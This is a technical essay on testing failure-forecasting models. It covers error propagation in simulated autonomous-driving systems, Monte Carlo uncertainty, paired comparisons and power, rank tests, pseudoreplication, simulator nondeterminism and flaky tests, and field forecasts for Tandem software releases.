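This benchmark has no decay curve and ignores when in the window each upstream error occurred. Comparing it with the triggering model would show how much the timing improves the forecast, which a comparison with a constant rate cannot show. The improvement may be small for a 20-second window if the effects last only a few seconds. In the steady numerical example, knowing only the number of upstream errors in the window gives five-sixths of the small reduction in expected squared error that knowing all their times would give.

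In an ex ante comparison, no model gets upstream data from after τ, so the triggering model needs an explicit forecast of upstream errors. The benchmarks should include the count from the most recent window. The test should also use more than one forecast origin, because the ranking of the benchmarks can change with the origin. With τ at second 140, the held-out window would contain 10 seconds without injection and 10 with it. Repeating the count from seconds 120 to 140 would then fall short by 10 times the difference between the rates with and without injection, while a constant rate would fall short by only about 2.9 times that difference. The constant rate would therefore be the stronger benchmark at second 140, although it is the weaker one at second 180.

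A window that spans a switch would also show what kind of information the triggering model used. If the model forecast the jump at second 150 from a record that ended at second 140, it must also have used either the schedule or upstream errors from after second 140.

### What a propagation model is for

There are reasons to model propagation besides forecast accuracy. Pan and colleagues point out that ignoring it can lead engineers to underestimate the risk of system failure. An error log also doesn't record which downstream errors began upstream, but the fitted model gives the probability that each one did, which helps engineers decide which module to repair.

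A propagation model can also forecast the effect of an untried change. In the numerical example, the constant-rate model, with a rate of 0.62, and the triggering model both forecast 12.4 errors in 20 units of time. If better detectors halved the upstream error rate, the triggering model would forecast 11.2. The constant-rate forecast would stay at 12.4 until enough new errors had accumulated to re-estimate the rate.

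Such a forecast needs a good estimate of G, which requires a lot of data. Pan and colleagues simulated records of 5,000 time units, each with about 3,100 downstream errors. For one upstream module, the estimates of G averaged 0.295, close to the true value of 0.3, but their standard deviation across records was 0.047, or about 16 percent of the true value.

Intermittent injection has drawbacks as a forecasting test, but it helps separate the baseline failure rate from the effect of propagation. If upstream errors arrive at a steady rate, a high baseline with weak propagation is hard to tell from a low baseline with strong propagation. Switching the injections on and off shows how much the downstream failure rate changes when the upstream errors stop.

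Injection also isolates the cause, because the researchers disturb only the detectors. Pan and colleagues name real operating data as the next step, where causes will be harder to separate. Fog can degrade the detectors and the localization module at the same time, without either affecting the other. In a model fitted to road data, this shared cause could appear as propagation from the detectors to the localization module, and the forecasts would then overstate the benefit of better detectors.

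## How many runs are needed to compare two models

A simulator can repeat a test under the same conditions with new random errors each time. Averaging the score over many runs reduces its random variation but does not eliminate it. The driving simulations used thirty runs per scenario. Whether that is enough depends on how much the models differ and how the analyst compares them.

### The uncertainty of an average over runs

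The MAE over R runs of one scenario is an average of R absolute errors, so its Monte Carlo standard error is s/√R, where s is the standard deviation of those errors. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) describes this standard error as the variation that would appear if someone repeated the whole study with different random numbers.

Suppose the count in the held-out window is Poisson with a mean of 10, and model A always forecasts 10. Its expected MAE is the noise floor of 2.50, and the standard deviation of its absolute errors, s, is 1.93. With 30 independent runs, the standard error is 0.35, so one study could easily report an MAE of 2.2 for this model and another 2.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 370 runs.

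Estimating coverage takes more runs. If a model's 90 percent prediction intervals are correct, the share of 30 runs in which the failure count falls inside them has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. Morris and colleagues calculate that it takes 1,900 runs to get a standard error of half a percentage point when the true coverage is 95 percent.

Few researchers report this uncertainty. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies in a 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, and 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Of the 87 that stated a number of repetitions, only four gave a reason for it. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found similar results for 100 psychology articles in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*. 77 percent did not report the uncertainty, even though a box plot counted as reporting it, and only 3 percent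 calculated how many repetitions they needed. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) lists leaving out the uncertainty as a questionable research practice, because it lets authors present random differences between methods as systematic ones.

### Averaging the errors or averaging the counts

An analyst can also average the predicted and observed counts over all the runs first, and then compare the two averages. Misses in opposite directions then cancel, so the error of the average count measures bias. As the number of runs grows, it approaches zero for any forecast that is right on average, while the MAE approaches the noise floor or something higher. Let model B forecast 12 in every run, when the true mean is still 10:

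| Expected score over 30 runs | Model A (forecasts 10) | Model B (forecasts 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the absolute errors (MAE) | 2.50 | 3.06 |
| Absolute error of the average count | 0.46 | 2.00 |

B looks more than four times as bad as A in the second row, but only 22 percent worse in the first. Both comparisons are correct, but they serve different purposes. The second row matters to a manager who has to budget for the total over many similar trips, while the first is more relevant when staffing each trip separately.

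Averaging the counts first can also hide the fact that a model is useless. A model that forecasts 5 in half the runs and 15 in the other half, at random, has no bias, but its MAE is 5.1. Readers can't always tell from the label which calculation an author made. Morris and colleagues found the term "mean error", which normally means bias, used for the mean absolute error formula.

### Refitting in every run or fitting once

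When an analyst refits the model in every run, each forecast includes the error from estimating the parameters on one short record. Pooling the fitting windows of all the runs and fitting once removes most of that error. Pan and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, including the fitting, thirty times.

The two designs can rank models differently. Suppose the failure rate rises steadily from 0.405 to 0.505 per second over 200 seconds, and the last 20 seconds, with an expected count of 10, are held out. A constant rate fitted to the first 180 seconds forecasts 9 on average, so it is biased. A straight line fitted by least squares is unbiased but has a second parameter to estimate. Their expected squared errors, which are easier to calculate here than MAEs, are:

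| Forecast | Refitted in every run | Fitted once to 30 pooled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Straight line | 14.9 | 10.2 |

Refitting favors the constant rate, because the line's extra parameter adds more error than it removes by reducing bias, while pooling favors the line. An engineer who will have one record from one car should refit in every run, since that reproduces the engineer's situation. Pooling is better for finding out which curve describes the system, but all thirty forecasts then share any error in the single fit, and the scatter of the errors between runs doesn't show this shared error.

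### Scoring both models on the same runs

Model B's expected MAE is 0.56 higher than A's. If each model gets its own 30 runs, the variances of the two MAEs add, so the difference has a standard error of 0.53. A difference about as large as its standard error is weak evidence that one model forecasts better than the other.

If both models forecast the same 30 runs, a strange run affects both scores. Sweeting, Slade and colleagues (2024), in *Potential outcome simulation for efficient head-to-head comparison of adaptive dose-finding designs*, give the general formula:

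variance of the difference = variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 · covariance

The simplest way to apply it is to subtract A's absolute error from B's in each run and work only with those paired differences. In this example, the difference is +2 if the count is 10 or lower (58 percent probability), 0 if it is 11 (11 percent), and −2 if it is 12 or higher (30 percent). The differences average 0.56 and have a standard deviation of 1.80, so the standard error of their mean over 30 runs is 1.80/√30 = 0.33.

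| | Same runs for both models | Separate runs for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference, 30 runs | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Chance that B has the lower MAE after 30 runs | 4% | 14% |
| Runs needed for 80% power | 81 | 210 for each model |

Pairing saves more runs when the two models' forecasts are more alike. If the second model forecast 10.2 instead of 12, pairing would cut the number of runs by a factor of about 190. Sweeting and colleagues compared two variants of a clinical trial design that usually recommended the same dose, and pairing reduced the simulation size they needed by a factor of about 30. A trial design decides which dose each patient gets, so two designs would normally generate different data. To pair them, they had to simulate every patient's response to every dose in advance. Forecasters seldom have this problem because a failure forecast doesn't change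 the failures, so the analyst only has to save each run and give it to both models.

Pairing helps only if the analysis uses it. *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* (2026) calculates its contrasts from paired differences and explicitly avoids adding the separate variances as though the methods were independent. A chart with a separate error bar for each model encourages readers to treat the models as independent. In the example, the bars would overlap, running from about 2.15 to 2.85 for A and from 2.67 to 3.45 for B, but readers can infer little about the paired difference from that overlap.

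As an example of a rule to set in advance, Siepe and colleagues suggest calling one method better if its score minus its standard error is higher than the other's score plus its standard error. This rule is lenient when the models are scored on separate runs, since one of two equally good models would be called better about 16 percent of the time. It is far too strict when they make nearly identical forecasts on the same runs. An interval for the paired difference avoids both problems.

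### Planning the number of runs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the approximate number of paired runs is

R = 7.85 · (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and d is the true difference. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. With s = 1.80 and d = 0.56, R is 81. Thirty paired runs give a power of just under 40 percent, so a study of that size would usually miss the difference between A and B.

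The models in the previous section's steady example are much harder to compare. A triggering model given every upstream error had a root mean squared error of 3.52, against 3.61 for a constant rate. Detecting that difference from squared errors with 80 percent power would take nearly 700 paired runs. If the driving scenarios with persistent weather were similar, thirty runs could not have shown which model was better. The gaps in the intermittent scenarios were probably large enough for thirty runs to detect, although Pan and colleagues call those MAEs "significantly lower" without naming a test.

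Bias is easier to detect than a difference in accuracy between two models. Model B forecasts 2 too many failures on average and counts have a standard deviation of 3.16, so 20 runs are enough to detect its bias with 80 percent power. Showing that B is worse than A takes four times as many. A comparison of squared errors, for example, tests whether the average count is below 11, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The true mean is 1 away from that midpoint but 2 away from B's forecast, and halving the distance quadruples the number of runs needed. An analyst who suspects that a model is biased should therefore test its signed errors.

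Nobody knows s or d beforehand. A small pilot study gives an estimate of s, and d should be the smallest difference that would matter to a user, though Siepe and colleagues know of no standard for choosing it. With 30 pilot runs and roughly normal differences, s is uncertain by about 13 percent, which makes the required number of runs uncertain by about 26 percent.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) set its numbers of repetitions from a pilot and did not change them after seeing any main result. Adding runs later is sometimes acceptable. Morris and colleagues point out that extending a simulation takes only computing time, and they planned to add runs to their own example if the estimates varied more than expected. Extending a simulation until the standard error is small enough does little harm, but extending it until the p-value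 falls below 0.05 raises the false positive rate. Someone who checks after 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 runs, and stops at the first significant result, will find a false difference between equal models about 14 percent of the time.

Three benchmarks in seven scenarios make 21 tests, so about one would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance even if all the models were equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by 21, which makes such false positives unlikely, but telling A from B then takes about 155 runs instead of 81.

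### Intervals and rank tests

A 95 percent confidence interval for the mean paired difference is the most direct summary. With 30 runs and typical results, B would be worse by an average of 0.56 failures per window, with an interval from −0.11 to 1.23. B is then probably worse, possibly by more than one failure per window, but the interval just includes zero, so the models could still be tied.

Papers often use rank tests instead, because these don't assume normal data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the paired differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. The sign test counts only how many times each model wins. In the comparison of A and B, every nonzero difference has the same size, so the two tests give the same result.

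*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) and *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (2025) both state that the Wilcoxon test assumes the differences are distributed symmetrically. Clustered failures can easily violate this assumption. Suppose model C is closer than model D by 1 failure in 27 runs but further off by 20 in the other three, where a cascade occurred. The Wilcoxon test favors C with a p-value of about 0.001, yet C's MAE is 1.1 higher. The test result mainly reflects typical runs, while the MAE includes the cascades in full. If the claim is about MAE, the analysis should use the mean difference, and it needs many more runs because so few contain cascades.

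The Friedman test extends the idea to three or more models. In each run, the analyst ranks the k models from best to worst, then adds up each model's ranks over all R runs to get its total Tⱼ. The test statistic is

S = 12 / (R · k · (k + 1)) · Σ (Tⱼ − R(k + 1)/2)²

If k models are equally good, each model's ranks over R runs should add up to a total close to R(k + 1)/2, and the Friedman statistic S approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose three models have average ranks of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Over 30 runs, S is 2.4 and the p-value is 0.30. Over 100 runs with the same average ranks, S is 8 and the p-value is 0.02.

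A significant result means that some of the models differ, but it doesn't identify which. The usual follow-up, the Nemenyi or mean-ranks test, compares the average ranks of each pair. *MARS* (2026) describes it as conservative, often missing real differences when there are few datasets. Benavoli and colleagues object more fundamentally that the result for two models depends on which others are in the study. In one of their examples, two algorithms each win on 10 of 20 datasets, by equal margins, and testing them alone gives a p-value of 1. When three other algorithms are included, the two algorithms' average ranks become 2 and 3.5, and the difference is significant. They recommend testing each pair directly and correcting for the number of pairs.

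### Why the size of the difference matters

In a paired comparison, the test statistic is approximately the average difference divided by s/√R. If the true difference is not exactly zero, this ratio grows with the square root of R, and the p-value approaches zero.

A p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the difference, so it shouldn't be used to rank how much worse two models are than A. The model that forecasts 10.2 when the true mean is 10 has an expected MAE 0.03 higher than A's. That 1.3 percent increase is too small to matter in practice, but after 1,000 paired runs the typical p-value is about one in ten million. Model B's disadvantage is 17 times larger, yet its typical p-value after 30 runs is 0.09.

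In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues describe another team's study, which used 8,000 simulations of a rocky reef to compare three formulas for how lobsters hunt sea urchins. The choice of formula had a statistically significant effect, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. The team attributed this result to its nearly 24,000 degrees of freedom, disregarded the test, and concluded from plots that the formula made little difference. White and colleagues would have preferred a measured effect size and a threshold for importance set beforehand.

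They also object that the null hypothesis is known to be false. The programmer put different formulas into the model, so the results must differ at least slightly, and a test that fails to find the difference has made an error. The same is nearly always true of two forecasting models, since their expected errors are hardly ever exactly equal. But knowing that the models differ doesn't show which is better. Thirty runs of a driving simulation can also take a long time, and the analyst then needs to know whether they are enough to establish the direction of the difference. A confidence interval shows both this and the size of the difference, so the analyst loses little by leaving out the p-value.

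### When a test fails to find a difference

A large study can find statistically significant differences that are too small to matter, while a small study can miss differences that do matter. The second problem affects a procedure that Pan and colleagues use to fit their triggering model faster. The full expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm considers every earlier upstream error as a possible cause of each downstream error, which is slow for long records. Their faster version cuts the record into K equal pieces and ignores triggering across the cuts. A larger K saves more time but misses more of the triggering.

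K is chosen by simulating R = 100 records with known parameters and fitting each one with the full method and with K = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 250 and 500. The relative error of the estimated parameters is calculated for each fit. A Friedman test first compares the full method with K = 2 and K = 5. If it finds no significant difference, K = 10 is added and the test is repeated, and so on until a result is significant. The chosen K is the largest one included before that result.

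For records of 500 time units, the p-values were 0.181, 0.226 and 0.026, so Pan and colleagues chose K = 10. (Their text gives the second as 0.260, which doesn't affect the choice.) For records of 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 units, they chose K = 20, 50 and 100. The pieces were 50 units long in all four cases, and they take this as a sign that the length of the pieces is what matters. That is plausible because, with β = 0.3, an error has almost no effect after 50 units, so only errors near a cut lose part of their influence.

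But the test does not show that the chosen K is as accurate as the full method. It shows that 100 records were too few to detect a difference at the 5 percent level. For a given set of average ranks, S is proportional to R, so the published p-values indicate how the choice could change:

| Records simulated, with the same average ranks | p-value up to K = 5 | p-value up to K = 10 | p-value up to K = 20 | Choice of K |
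|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 20 or more |
| 100 (as published) | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.03 | not reached | not reached | full method |

Average ranks depend partly on chance, so 200 new records would not give exactly these values. Still, any real loss of accuracy becomes easier to detect as R grows. A simulation with a smaller R therefore leads to a coarser, faster approximation, even though R is unrelated to how much accuracy the user can give up.

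Testing all the methods together also makes one bad method harder to detect. Suppose K = 100 does worse than the full method in 61 of 100 records. A Friedman test of those two alone gives a p-value of 0.03. If we add five other versions that perform just like the full method, and K = 100 also does worse than each of them in 61 records, the p-value rises to 0.09, which is not significant at the 0.05 level.

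For the longest records, the two methods gave different estimates that the test did not detect. The estimated strength of triggering from the first upstream module averaged 0.281 with K = 100 and 0.295 with the full method. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors, even without accounting for both methods having analyzed the same records. The estimated baseline was higher with K = 100, at 0.494 compared with 0.481, and closer to its true value of 0.5. The combined error could therefore stay about the same while the errors in individual estimates changed. This may not matter for forecasting a total count, but an engineer using the fitted model to predict the benefit of better detectors would get an answer about 5 percent lower with K = 100 than with the full method.

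To support a claim that two methods are practically equal, the analyst must first state how large a loss is acceptable, perhaps 2 percent of the full method's error. The faster method passes only if the whole confidence interval for the paired loss lies below that limit. With few runs, the interval is wide and the faster method usually fails, so extra runs make it easier for a good approximation to pass.

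## When repeated runs are not independent evidence

The 81 paired runs are enough to tell model A from model B only if each run is an independent sample of the conditions that the conclusion covers. Repeated runs of one scenario are usually independent in a narrower sense, because chance events differ from run to run but most of the conditions stay the same.

### Conditions that every run shares

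Thirty runs of a driving scenario typically use the same simulator, route, software version, schedule of injected errors and held-out window. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the injector draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each planned injection and adds an error if the number is at or below the set probability. These draws can differ between runs, but each scenario's injection schedule and held-out window stay the same. Pan and colleagues describe no changes to the route or traffic between runs.

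More runs average out random variation but don't remove errors that all the runs share. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, describe a scenario in the driving simulator CARLA where a software bug let the car drive through a street barrier on all ten runs, and CARLA recorded from zero to five collisions. They suspect a fault in that version's collision sensor, which could log several collisions in a single frame. The average count over a thousand runs would be very precise but could still be wrong, because every run would share any sensor fault.

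### The variance of an average over scenarios

Suppose an analyst makes R runs in each of S scenarios and averages a score over all of them. The score could be one model's absolute error, or the difference between two models' errors on the same run. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the true average score between scenarios, and σ_w the standard deviation between runs of the same scenario. If the scenarios are a random sample, the variance of the overall average is

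σ_b²/S + σ_w²/(SR)

Only the second term contains R. With S = 7, R = 30 and both standard deviations equal to 2, the terms are 0.571 and 0.019, which gives a standard error of 0.77. An analyst who treated all 210 runs as independent would calculate √(8/210), or 0.20. More runs per scenario barely help, but more scenarios do:

| Scenarios | Runs in each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
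| 7 | 30 | 210 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 300 | 2,100 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 7 | 210 | 0.39 |
| 70 | 3 | 210 | 0.28 |
| 210 | 1 | 210 | 0.20 |

If two models are equally good on average over all possible scenarios, a test at the 5 percent level that treats the 210 runs as independent will show a significant difference between them about 60 percent of the time. A simple correction is to average the runs within each scenario and then analyze the seven averages. The 95 percent confidence interval then extends about 1.9 either side of the average, compared with 0.4 when the runs are treated as independent.

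The first term belongs in the formula only if the scenarios represent a larger population, as when an analyst draws trips at random from a fleet's logs and simulates each one. If a company's car must pass a fixed list of seven tests, the uncertainty about the average over those seven comes only from the runs, so the standard error is √(4/210), or 0.14. This smaller standard error does not apply to predictions about any other test.

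Pan and colleagues' seven scenarios are closer to a fixed list, because the researchers chose the weather conditions and the schedules. But their conclusion about intermittent errors in general goes beyond that list. All three intermittent scenarios switch injection on and off at the same moments, so their 90 runs test only one schedule. If the score varied between schedules with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error could not fall below 2, however many times they ran that schedule. They also could not estimate that variation from a single schedule.

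### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for a treatment effect when the treatments have no replicates or the replicates are not statistically independent. For example, an ecologist who fertilizes one pond, leaves another alone and takes thirty water samples from each still has only one pond per treatment. Any difference between the two sets of samples could come from other differences between the ponds rather than from the fertilizer. Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27 percent of them, or 48 percent of those that used statistical tests.

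Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, recalls naming three common forms, and each has a counterpart in forecast tests:

- Simple pseudoreplication is the case of the two ponds. In a simulation, it would be a general claim about intermittent errors based on many runs of one schedule.
- Temporal pseudoreplication treats repeated measurements of one unit over time as separate units. Five held-out windows cut from a single run are an example.
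- Sacrificial pseudoreplication occurs when a study has real replicates but the analyst pools the samples from all of them. Treating seven scenarios as 210 independent runs does this. Pan and colleagues avoid it by reporting each scenario separately.

Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, object that the doctrine of pseudoreplication became a standard for accepting or rejecting papers with very little critical analysis. For simulation studies, the variance formula is more useful than the label because it lets an analyst use all 210 runs without treating them as independent. But no analysis can estimate the variation between schedules from a study that used only one schedule.

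### Copies of the same run

A simulator's random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, or starting value. If every run uses the same seed and nothing else varies, thirty runs produce thirty copies of one log. The standard deviation between runs and the calculated Monte Carlo error are then both zero, which is easy to notice. Partial duplication is harder to spot. If thirty runs use five seeds six times each, the usual formula underestimates the standard error by a factor of about 2.4.

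Osikowicz and colleagues generated 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, and ran each one ten times. All the vehicles followed the same trajectories in every run of a scenario, so the 2,000 runs produced only 200 different results. This repeatability is useful for debugging because an engineer can replay a crash exactly, but nine of every ten runs were redundant for estimating an average.

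They also found that MetaDrive did not reset properly when they ran several scenarios in sequence as the guidelines recommended. With that kind of fault, one run can affect the next even if each has its own seed. Explicitly reinitializing the simulator before each scenario solved the problem.

### Identical settings, different results

The opposite fault occurs when runs that should be identical differ. High-fidelity simulators often use game engines, which divide the work among many threads. The operating system schedules these threads, and the order in which they run can change the results of arithmetic. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a very slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A tiny difference in a car's position can then determine whether it reaches a junction just before or just after another car.

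Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured this effect in CARLA. They set up six encounters at a T-junction, gave every car and pedestrian a fixed path, and repeated each encounter 1,000 times. They fixed the simulator's time step and ran other programs alongside it to vary the load on the computer. For each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of every position across the repeats. These are the largest values they found:

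| Encounter | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian, second car nearby | 59 cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without collision | less than a billionth of a centimeter |

Collisions and heavy load increased the differences between runs. About five seconds after the car hit the pedestrian, the path of the second car, which was not involved, also began to vary. Chance and colleagues kept the variation below 1 centimeter by holding the load to 75 percent or less and discarding everything after a collision. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the effect of load but did not remove it. Running many simulations at once to save time raises the load and may therefore change the results.

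A small number of repeats can miss the problem. In an earlier trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost perfectly, while the other three differed by more than about 10 centimeters. At that rate, thirty repeats would all agree 91 percent of the time.

Differences between repeated runs matter for a reliability test when they change the failure counts. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, controlling the driving system's own randomness, and counted eight kinds of violation. The counts changed between repeats in 40 scenarios, or 31 percent. Among those 40, the standard deviation of the number of collisions with other vehicles averaged 0.30 and reached 1.58. At one four-way stop, the car sometimes crossed safely, sometimes hit another car, sometimes got stuck, and sometimes got stuck and then caused several collisions.

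In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati studied flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. They ran every test ten times in the simulators CARLA and BeamNG, with seeds fixed wherever the simulators allowed it. Each percentage below is the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs, and the range covers different safety requirements.

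| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several separate modules) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so the rate depends heavily on what happens in the test. With no other cars on the road, small differences have fewer ways to grow.

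Discarding tests with inconsistent results would remove many close calls, where failure is neither certain nor impossible, and make the counts look more predictable than they are. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports leaving flaky tests, 1 to 5 percent of the total, out of its dataset. But when Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 variable tests, only one showed something physically impossible, a street that vanished beneath the car. Eleven showed unstable driving, and 28 showed ordinary driving with different outcomes.

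*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency as sources of inconsistent results. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA does not record how many vehicles and pedestrians it successfully placed in a scene. Two runs with the same settings may therefore differ in traffic, and so in exposure, without any sign of it in the log.

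Timing differences make the runs vary, but they are a poor substitute for different driving conditions because they depend on the computer. An analyst can measure how much of the variation comes from timing by running one seed many times and then many seeds once each. If the failure count has a standard deviation of 1 in the first set and 2 in the second, timing accounts for about a quarter of the variance. A comparison of two forecasting models is still fair as long as both receive the same saved logs.

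### Why injected error rates do not forecast the road

Pan and colleagues took their injection probabilities from published error rates, which makes the simulated errors more realistic than arbitrary values would. But the number of errors in the simulation still depends on rates the researchers set, so forecasting that number accurately does not show that the rates are right for any particular car.

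Two error records can have the same average rate but very different long gaps in detection, so the timing of errors matters as well as their rate. The simulation records data 20 times a second. If the injector made a separate draw each time, with the 60 percent miss probability used for fog, the chance of a detector missing an object for a whole second would be about 1 in 27,000. But real fog does not clear between images, so a detector that misses a car once will probably miss it in the next image too.

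Errors in different detectors may also coincide. Pan and colleagues assume that parallel modules err independently under given weather conditions. If the camera-based and laser-based detectors each miss 60 percent of objects, both miss 36 percent of objects when their errors are independent, but 60 percent when they always fail on the same ones. Published error rates for each detector are not enough to tell which case holds.

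Forecasting errors on the road also requires knowing how often each condition occurs. Suppose a system makes 1 error an hour in clear weather and 20 in fog. A study that weights the two equally would report an average of 10.5 errors an hour. A fleet that spends 2 percent of its time in fog would average about 1.4, even if both simulated rates were correct.

Finally, the simulated system may behave differently from the real one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge continuing concerns about the realism of simulated driving. *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset paper on simulated driving tests, notes that drones have behaved differently in simulation and in the real world. A perception module can make errors on real images that it never makes on rendered ones, and vice versa.

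### What better evidence costs

The easiest improvement is to give each run its own injection schedule. Thirty runs with thirty random schedules take no more computing time than thirty runs with one. The scores will vary more from run to run, so the standard error within a scenario will rise, but it will now include the variation between schedules. The analyst also has to save every schedule and seed so that others can reproduce the runs.

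Moving the held-out window needs no new simulation either. A 200-second run can provide forecasts from seconds 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180. This requires four more fits per run, and the fits for earlier windows have a shorter record to use. The five errors from one run still count as one unit in the analysis.

New scenarios cost more, because someone has to design and check each one. If setting up a scenario costs as much as c runs, the number of runs per scenario that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

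R = (σ_w/σ_b) · √c

If the standard deviations are equal and setting up a new scenario takes the same resources as nine runs, the best choice is three runs per scenario. Thirty would be best only if setting up a new scenario took the same resources as 900 runs.

Running time can still limit how often a test is repeated. Transfuser took Amini and colleagues an average of 12 minutes per run, or 200 hours for 1,000 runs, so they dropped it from their later experiments. To check a simulator for inconsistent results, Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 scenarios 10 times each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes a run. Fewer repeats take less time but are less reliable. With CARLA's autopilot, comparing two runs of each test revealed only 37 percent of the tests with varying results that Amini and colleagues found with ten runs.

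To test whether a model carries over to new conditions, the analyst can hold out whole scenarios instead of the end of each run. Pan and colleagues' persistent and intermittent snow scenarios use the same injection probabilities, so a fair test requires holding out both together. The same applies to rain and to fog. This requires no extra simulation, but it leaves only four tests: clear weather, snow, rain and fog. The forecasts will probably also be worse than those from a model fitted to the same scenario, because the model will not have been fitted to data from the held-out weather.

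Reporting each scenario separately takes only some extra space, and it shows readers whether a model wins everywhere or only under one kind of schedule. If Pan and colleagues' model and one benchmark were equally likely to win each scenario, and the scenarios were independent, the model would have a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven. The scenarios are not independent, because of the shared schedule and repeated weather settings, so the seven wins are weaker evidence than they would be if that calculation applied.

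Running tests in a second simulator can help reveal faults shared by every run in the first. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes digital siblings, an approach that places more trust in test results when two simulators agree. The analyst must build compatible tests for both simulators and connect the driving system to each. This can be difficult. Osikowicz and colleagues used a different driving system in MetaDrive because the one from their CARLA tests would not easily run there. Two simulators can also agree on a wrong result if the same unrealistic assumption is built into both.

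Checking whether the simulated counts match those on the road requires field data, which take a lot of driving to collect. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, collecting 100 disengagements takes about 1.2 million miles. Those counts still would not be directly comparable with the simulated ones, because Pan and colleagues' simulation records missed detections and localization errors rather than disengagements. The researchers point out that most public datasets cover either single modules or the whole system, without the links between stages that a propagation model needs. For a direct check, a fleet operator would have to log errors in each module, and someone would have to establish what was actually on the road at the time.

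## Forecast tests on real failure records

A real project or fleet has only one history, and nobody can rerun it with new random numbers. Holding out the end of the record gives a single outcome from one team, one series of releases and one group of users. The nearest substitute for repeated runs is to repeat the test on other projects. Few studies do this, and researchers have used one of the largest collections of failure records only to test how well the curves fit.

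### From testers to customers

Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, tested forecasts on four software releases from the computer maker Tandem. The fitting window was the entire system test period, which lasted 12 to 20 weeks, and the held-out window was the first year after the software shipped. Wood fitted a Goel-Okumoto curve to each release's running total of defects by least squares, using processor time as the exposure. The forecast was the eventual total predicted by the curve minus the defects already found.

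| Release | Predicted total, 53–71% of the way through the test | Predicted total at the end | Found in the test | Forecast for the field | Found in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 133 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 203 | 184 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 163 | 84 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 84 | 52 | 42 | 10 | 9 |

Three of the four field forecasts missed by 3 defects or fewer. The forecast for Release 2 was 56 too high, which brings the MAE to 15.3. Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, so its defects had little chance of being found. Release 3 was a similar product, and its testing overlapped with that of Release 2. Wood therefore combined the two in a model with a change partway through. It forecast 33 defects, and customers and Tandem staff found 28. Replacing the separate forecasts for Releases 2 and 3 with the combined one lowers the MAE to 2.3.

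It is unclear whether the combined forecast was made without knowledge of the result. Wood writes that the poor forecast for Release 2 prompted a closer look at that release, but also that the changes to the models were made during testing, not in hindsight. Release 4 also needed an adjustment. Groups outside the main test team were reporting many of the defects, so Wood added their test hours. Wood acknowledges that no single method worked for every release. Wood also multiplied all the counts by an undisclosed factor to protect confidential data, so readers can't calculate the noise floor or judge how much of the accuracy was luck.

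The forecasts depended heavily on how exposure was measured. When Wood fitted Release 4 against calendar weeks instead of processor time, the fit produced no prediction until week 15. It then predicted a total of 457 defects, which dropped to 85 by week 19. Over the same weeks, the forecasts based on processor time moved only from 48 to 52, and the actual total after a year in the field was 51.

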